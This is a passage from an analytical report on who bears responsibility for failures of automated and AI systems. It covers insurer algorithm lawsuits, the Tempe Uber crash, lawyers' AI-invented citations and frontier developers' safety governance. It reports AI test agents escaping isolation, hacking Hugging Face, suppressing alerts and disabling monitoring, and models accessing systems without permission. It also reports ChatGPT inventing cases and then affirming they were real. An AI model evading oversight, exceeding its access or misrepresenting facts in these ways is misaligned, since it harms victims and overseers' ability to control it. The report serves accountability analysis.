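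According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The two sides proposed 29 October as the date for the patients to ask to represent a wider class. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027, more than four years after the patients sued. A second class action over PXDX is under way in Connecticut.

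### UnitedHealth's promise about its staff

UnitedHealth, another American insurer, denies that its algorithm made coverage decisions. The families of two deceased members sued it in 2023 over nH Predict, a tool its subsidiary naviHealth developed to estimate how long patients need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the tool overrode physicians' decisions, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

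UnitedHealth's coverage documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. Judge John Tunheim let the families sue for breach of that promise, but dismissed several of their other legal claims because federal law displaced them. An insurer whose documents made no such promise might have had the whole case dismissed. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage, calling that a "faulty premise", and the court has not yet ruled on whether it does.

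The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to give the families documents on how its tool works and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also disclose how it paid, evaluated and disciplined the care coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations. It does not have to disclose the source code. This limit is sensible, because a doctor's freedom to disagree with a tool depends more on what happens to her when she does than on the code.

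The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase justifies asking for records, but it doesn't prove that the tool made the decisions, since the company could have tightened its policies at the same time.

UnitedHealth must also produce its internal AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict and name the board's members. Many companies have such committees, and probably few expected opposing lawyers to read the minutes. Minutes that record hard questions and a test of the tool would help an insurer. A company that wrote less down to avoid exposure would struggle to prove that its committee had done anything.

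The families also want damages for every member who paid for the insurance, including those whose claims UnitedHealth handled correctly. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, describes these damages as the amount members overpaid. The families are treating human decisions as a feature of the product. If that feature were worth $5 a month, 100,000 members would have overpaid by $12 million in two years. UnitedHealth wants to add a defence based on rates filed with regulators, and the families object that it is too late. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota had already postponed the deadlines for evidence and class certification in its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026).

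### The moral crumple zone and the Tempe crash

The defendants in these cases are companies, but when an automated system kills someone, prosecutors may look for a person to charge. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and pilots with little practice in such conditions had to take over within seconds. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them unpractised.

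On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over if necessary, was in the driver's seat and looked up about a second before the impact. Police found that her phone had been streaming a television show, and her lawyers said she had only been listening to it.

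The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not decide guilt, reported in late 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, when she was roughly 100 metres away. Uber's software did not account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk, so it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it lost track of where she was heading. When it detected an emergency, it waited a second before acting, because Uber wanted to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Volvo, which made the car, simulated 20 versions of the crash, and the factory-fitted braking avoided the collision in 17 of them.

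The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test vehicle from two to one. It had cameras pointed at its operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

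Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber. In March 2019, eight months before the board published its findings on the company, an Arizona county attorney announced that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime and gave little explanation. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed sum.

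Uber paid, and Vasquez got the criminal record. Elish's term fits how differently prosecutors treated the two, but it fits Vasquez's own conduct less well. She had a working brake pedal, a view of the road and one main task, while a recruiter who gets only a score and 12 seconds has no equivalent of these. But Uber had asked Vasquez to stay alert, alone, on a route she had driven dozens of times, in a car that seldom needed her, and people are known to do this badly. When Uber resumed testing on public roads that December, it put two people in each vehicle again.

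### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Lawyers who rely on chatbots have much more control over the result. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a brief, and it invented six court decisions. When the other side couldn't find them, he asked ChatGPT whether they were real, and it answered that they were. His colleague Peter LoDuca had signed the brief without reading any of the cases. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 together. He faulted them for standing by the cases after the court questioned them, but he did not object to lawyers using AI.

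Anyone could have caught the mistake by looking up six citations, and lawyers had a duty to verify their filings long before chatbots existed. Nobody had given Schwartz a quota or hidden the information from him. His firm bore some blame because its legal database had only limited access to federal cases, but he could have found real federal decisions elsewhere or asked for help.

Other courts have divided the blame within a team. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a lawyer used his firm's in-house AI tool and filed a motion in which eight of the nine cited cases did not exist. The judge fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined two colleagues $1,000 each for signing the motion without reading it. The colleagues were held responsible because they had been free to check it before signing.

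In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer at one firm used AI to produce an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who put its false citations into a brief without knowing where they came from. The retired judge handling the dispute ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000 and chose not to penalise any individual. A similar failure occurred at Gagua's Dutch regulator, where each team thought another had done the work.

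In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), an Alabama judge reprimanded three lawyers over AI-invented citations and removed them from the case, but spared their firm because it had acted reasonably to prevent such misuse. This resembles the British test for senior managers, applied to an employer. England's High Court warned in June 2025 that it would in future ask whether the heads of chambers and law firms had done enough to prevent lawyers from misusing AI in this way. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, has collected hundreds of decisions about AI-invented material, so warnings to individual lawyers have not been enough.

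### Telling fair blame from scapegoating

Sterz and colleagues' conditions for moral responsibility help decide whether someone deserves any blame. The table applies them to three people and shows who set each person's working conditions.

| | Tempe operator | Lawyer who filed invented cases | Cigna doctor, as the patients allege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to prevent the harm | Could brake or steer | Could remove the citation | Could refuse to sign a denial |
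| Information | The road ahead | Free or cheap case databases | Codes, but no patient file |
| Time | Probably enough, if she had been watching | Minutes per citation | About a second per claim |
| Who set the conditions | Uber | Mostly the lawyer | Cigna |
| Who has faced the consequences | The operator, with a conviction, and Uber, with a settlement | The lawyer, sometimes the firm | Cigna alone is being sued |

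Scapegoating is easy to recognise when the person blamed could not have prevented the harm. It is harder to recognise when the person was at fault and others use that as a reason not to investigate anyone else. Vasquez deserved some blame, but it was also convenient to end the criminal case with her. Holding Uber more responsible would not have meant excusing her, because one party's blame does not reduce another's.

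The safety researcher James Reason recommended a substitution test for such cases, which means asking whether another competent person in the same position would probably have made the same mistake. If so, punishing this person will do little to prevent the next failure. The lawyers who filed invented citations mostly fail that test, because a careful lawyer looks cases up. The Cigna doctors have a much better excuse. ProPublica reports that one of them denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken 6,050 hours at three minutes each. It also reports that Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards on how many claims they cleared, and any doctor who kept up would have had to stop reading the claims.

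The Tempe case is less clear, because many operators would have let their attention wander but fewer would have had a show playing. The test is also weak where a bad habit can become so common that nearly everyone passes. The doctors could have objected to signing, and a medical licence arguably obliges them to, but the company is the better defendant because it designed the process and collected the savings.

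### Why these cases can't show how common failures are

Lawsuits show how well a firm's account of its oversight holds up when someone with access to its records challenges it. Judge Drozd considered how much time the doctor spent before signing, and the Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose its staff incentives. Survey respondents who say that people review everything don't face this kind of scrutiny.

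But very few failures lead to a court ruling. A rejected applicant usually doesn't know that software scored her, and a patient with a $350 bill will seldom hire a lawyer. Most disputes that do start end in private settlements. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so no jury decided how much of her death was the company's responsibility. Well-run oversight also rarely appears in court records, because it gives people less to sue about.

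The invented citations are easier to count, because opponents and judges look cases up and the rulings are public. But nobody can calculate a failure rate from the hundreds of known failures, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers have drafted with AI and checked properly. Of the four lawsuits against companies, only Moffatt's has ended in an order to pay. If Cigna and UnitedHealth go to trial, the public may learn how long their reviewers spent on each claim, but most of those records will probably stay private if the companies settle.

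## How frontier AI developers assign responsibility

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, publish policies on who decides whether a model is safe enough to build, use internally or sell. A few executives make these decisions for an entire model, whereas a recruiter who checks a hiring tool decides about one applicant at a time.

### Who can approve or stop a model

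Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company's experts draft a report on the risks of its models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the report is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. Afterwards, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic, and it is meant to choose most of the board.

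The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose. This exception is sensible because a company could use that argument to excuse almost anything. But the two executives will probably be the first to judge how heavily their case depends on it, and they can avoid a vote by emphasising other arguments.

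At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff can recommend releasing a model, testing it further or adding protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, leadership can reject this advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions. An appendix to the April 2025 version defines leadership as the chief executive or someone he designates, and lets the board reverse those decisions.

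The committee's power also has a stronger basis than company policy. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the committee could halt a release. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair in 2024, when chief executive Sam Altman left the committee. It also reports that the 2025 framework did not name the advisory group's members, so outsiders could not tell whether they were also responsible for shipping products.

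Google DeepMind assigns responsibility to committees. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* gave "appropriate corporate governance bodies" the job of approving the company's response to a dangerous capability. It listed three internal councils as examples but did not specify which council had to agree or who would settle a dispute between them.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind (2025 framework) |
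|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Staff experts and internal critics | Safety Advisory Group | Not specified |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or someone he designates | One or more internal councils |
| Who else can block a model | The board and the trust, when marginal risk is a major part of the case | The board and its safety committee | Nobody named |
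| Outside review | Compulsory in limited cases | Optional | Optional |

Anthropic's outside reviews can come too late to affect a decision. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board getting it and have 30 days to comment. If the executives approve a model and send the board the report on 1 March, the review could appear on 7 April, after the model has been in use for five weeks. Anthropic must get a review only if a model is close to automating AI research and the public report leaves out information that an outside expert would need to judge the risk.

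Since April, the trust has also been able to demand a review, and it must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic. Before these changes, a commenter on the post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* doubted that the trust would be a meaningful check. There is now less reason for that doubt, because the trust can get independent information. But the trust still cannot veto changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust.

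Most of these rules are promises that the companies can change. Anthropic has revised its policy four times since replacing it in February 2026, and publishes each version by the day it takes effect. In May, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal compliance. OpenAI sends its board committee important changes "for oversight" and publishes them within 30 days, so the public could learn of a weaker rule a month after it took effect.

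Companies can also eliminate these posts. OpenAI has dissolved its Preparedness team, which worked on extreme risks, and divided the team's duties among other groups, CTech reports, citing the Financial Times. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said this would integrate safety more deeply with research and model development. He may be right, since safety specialists who work alongside researchers will hear about problems earlier. But each group may also assume that another is covering a particular risk, as the teams at Gagua's Dutch regulator did.

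### The EU's four responsibilities

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, separates these jobs in more detail. Companies can sign it to show how they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models, but the duties apply whether or not they sign. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused. The Code divides responsibility for severe, large-scale risks into four parts.

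| Responsibility | The work | Who the Code suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces the risks | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | Executives whose work creates the risks, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Help the owners and check their work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
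| Assurance | Tell the overseers whether the process works | Internal audit, with outside assessors where appropriate |

The Code's division of responsibility closely resembles the banks' three lines of defence, with a board committee above them. Its most demanding requirement is that the executive who monitors the risks must not run the work that creates them. In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer. Someone with a research job like his could own risks under the Code, but Anthropic would need somebody else to monitor them.

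Under the Code, companies should also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and protect employees who raise concerns. If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must report the breach to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of the model's involvement.

OpenAI assigns its European responsibilities to its Irish subsidiary, whose directors oversee these risks for EU purposes. They could presumably refuse to offer a model in Europe, but they have much less control over a dangerous test in San Francisco. The worst incidents of 2026 happened during testing.

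### American laws and the White House accord

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required the largest developers to publish a framework describing their internal governance. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation if they do not follow it. This makes some company promises legally enforceable, though a company can still comply by making only modest promises. The Act does not require developers to name a responsible executive or undergo an outside audit. OpenAI's framework makes a company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for compliance, whereas a British bank would have to name a manager.

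Developers must also give staff who work on severe risks an anonymous way to report concerns, and pass those reports to directors every quarter. They must tell the state about "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape its controls also counts, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. This law might therefore not require a company to report that its agents broke into a stranger's computers.

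New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is now similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would also have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, which is closer to the British approach.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord therefore includes audits, which California's law does not, but it is voluntary. A company that breaks it would not be fined, though its reputation could suffer.

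### Who was watching when the agents got out

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills left an environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI's technical report and press accounts give this sequence:

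| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the incident |

The victim went public four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers. OpenAI then announced the incident within a day, which would have met the EU's five-day deadline if that deadline applied. But by then, eight days had passed since the attack ended. Such deadlines start only when a company learns what happened, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time to report.

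OpenAI had assured the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight, according to a lawsuit by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped before the attack, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. In October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An employee who watches the alerts is on the loop, but she can't stop an agent if it suppresses them, so the monitoring has to run on a system that the agents can't change.

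The public also learned late about an earlier intrusion in Australia. OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to the complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's admission followed the Hugging Face disclosure, so the public learned of the intrusion at least three weeks after it happened. Telling the victim quickly matters even more than telling the public, because a victim that doesn't know about an intrusion can't check what the intruder saw or close the way in. OpenAI's framework provides for reports to authorities "within the required deadlines" but sets no deadline for telling a victim.

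The complaint also states that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The company reported these incidents itself, and IBTimes UK notes that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, but a board that relied on public disclosures would have missed about two-thirds of the incidents.

Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models accessed real companies' systems without permission, Protos reports in *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. The incidents involved tests dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. According to a critic's list quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a "misconfiguration", then later backed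 away from that explanation.

Developers also hire contractors, such as the security company Irregular, to run cyber tests, so each side can blame the other when a test goes wrong. Suppose a contractor accidentally leaves a test network connected to the internet, and the model uses the connection to enter a real company's computers and continues once inside. The contractor is responsible for the open connection. The developer is responsible for training a model that would do this, and for deciding whether anyone watches the test live and can stop it.

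The contract can reduce this problem by naming one person on each side who can end a test immediately. Otherwise, the contractor may see strange traffic and assume it is part of the developer's test, while the developer assumes the contractor's network is sealed. The victim has no contract with either and should not have to wait for them to agree on who was at fault.

### Who faces the consequences

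Bonta filed his lawsuit on 16 November against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. He alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers a community. He blames "an internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He has named no executive or engineer as a defendant, though the suit allows more defendants to be added.

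This distributes blame better than prosecutors did after the Tempe crash, when they charged only the operator. An engineer who missed an alert could be a convenient person to blame for tests that her managers designed and approved. Suing a company does not establish which executive accepted the risk, but the evidence in this case might, if OpenAI has to disclose who approved the tests and what the advisory group told them.

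The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But a court could count many more violations, and Bonta also wants orders that would make OpenAI change its practices and surrender profits, which would be much harder to treat as a routine business expense.

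OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic's disclosures support the claim that the problem is widespread. But other labs' failures don't show that OpenAI's precautions were reasonable. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### Pauses and commercial pressure

After the attack, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and began rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It restarted the run on 28 August. In September, after an agent got past internet restrictions, OpenAI paused further training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the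 October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

OpenAI's own rules gave these decisions to its leadership. The pauses show that executives would accept delays to a valuable product, at least after a public failure, but not that the advisory group or the board could make an unwilling chief executive stop. A better test would be a case where he wanted to release a model and the committee refused.

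In February 2026, before its own incidents became public, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. In the new policy, Anthropic explains the change as a response to a "collective action problem": if one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

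Readers commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online post about the change, disagreed about whether Anthropic had ever promised to pause alone. Anthropic's description of the old policy largely supports those who thought it had, since the commitment applied "without regard to" what other developers did.

Anthropic now promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or no longer believes its lead is significant. If all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until it can match those measures. Neither promise applies when Anthropic has no clear lead and a relevant competitor lacks strong safety measures, which is when the pressure to continue would be strongest.

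Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a short pause by one company may do little good if a less careful rival catches up. But Anthropic itself judges how careful its rivals are, and it earns more if it decides to continue. It has filed to sell shares to the public, which will give it more investors who care about delays. The requirement that the board and the trust approve arguments about marginal risk is therefore more important than it was under the old policy.

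In November Anthropic delayed training its next frontier model, though no rule required it to. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company postponed the start by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted this. If Anthropic led an American rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up half of that lead.

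Commercial pressure can also favour caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, that competitors became more interested in those practices after losing candidates, and that customers sometimes have the same effect. This gives a company a reason to be safer, but mainly in ways that recruits and customers can see. They would notice a delayed model more easily than a poorly monitored test.

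Amodei also admits that his strategy works better for a leading company, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. He opposes stopping AI development altogether, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. The November delay shows that the current chief executive is willing to lose some time. A binding rule would matter more if he changed his mind or someone else took his job.

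### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the incident happened much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, has an interest in this argument because it wants to do embedded evaluations, but it is right that a check before release can't prevent an accident during training.

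Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work. The team's six members have office space, company computers and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model design. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can object publicly without revealing the removed information, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

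OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a research group, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will help OpenAI's researchers analyse models during training and publish what it learns.

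Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls, according to the group's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI decides what they can access but has agreed that they can publicly explain the limits of their work. This right is valuable because readers can learn little from a favorable report if they don't know what the assessors were unable to see.

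NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot falls short of that pledge. A four-month project can find faults in the systems it covers, but an evaluator with wider access is more likely to notice a risk that nobody thought to include.

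Financial interests could also compromise the evaluators. Anthropic wants them to be financially independent of the company they assess, but it has chosen Accenture, a consultancy that makes money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for these evaluations, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund this work and no standard for what evaluators should see or report. If every developer paid a fee into a common fund, evaluators would have less reason to please any particular company.

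Anthropic also states that it remains responsible for the safety of its models and that evaluators "do not reduce our accountability." This is right, because evaluators can publish a warning, but the company still decides whether to train or release the model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation that would let regulators overrule him and block a model's release, or even its internal training and use, if the risks were unacceptable.
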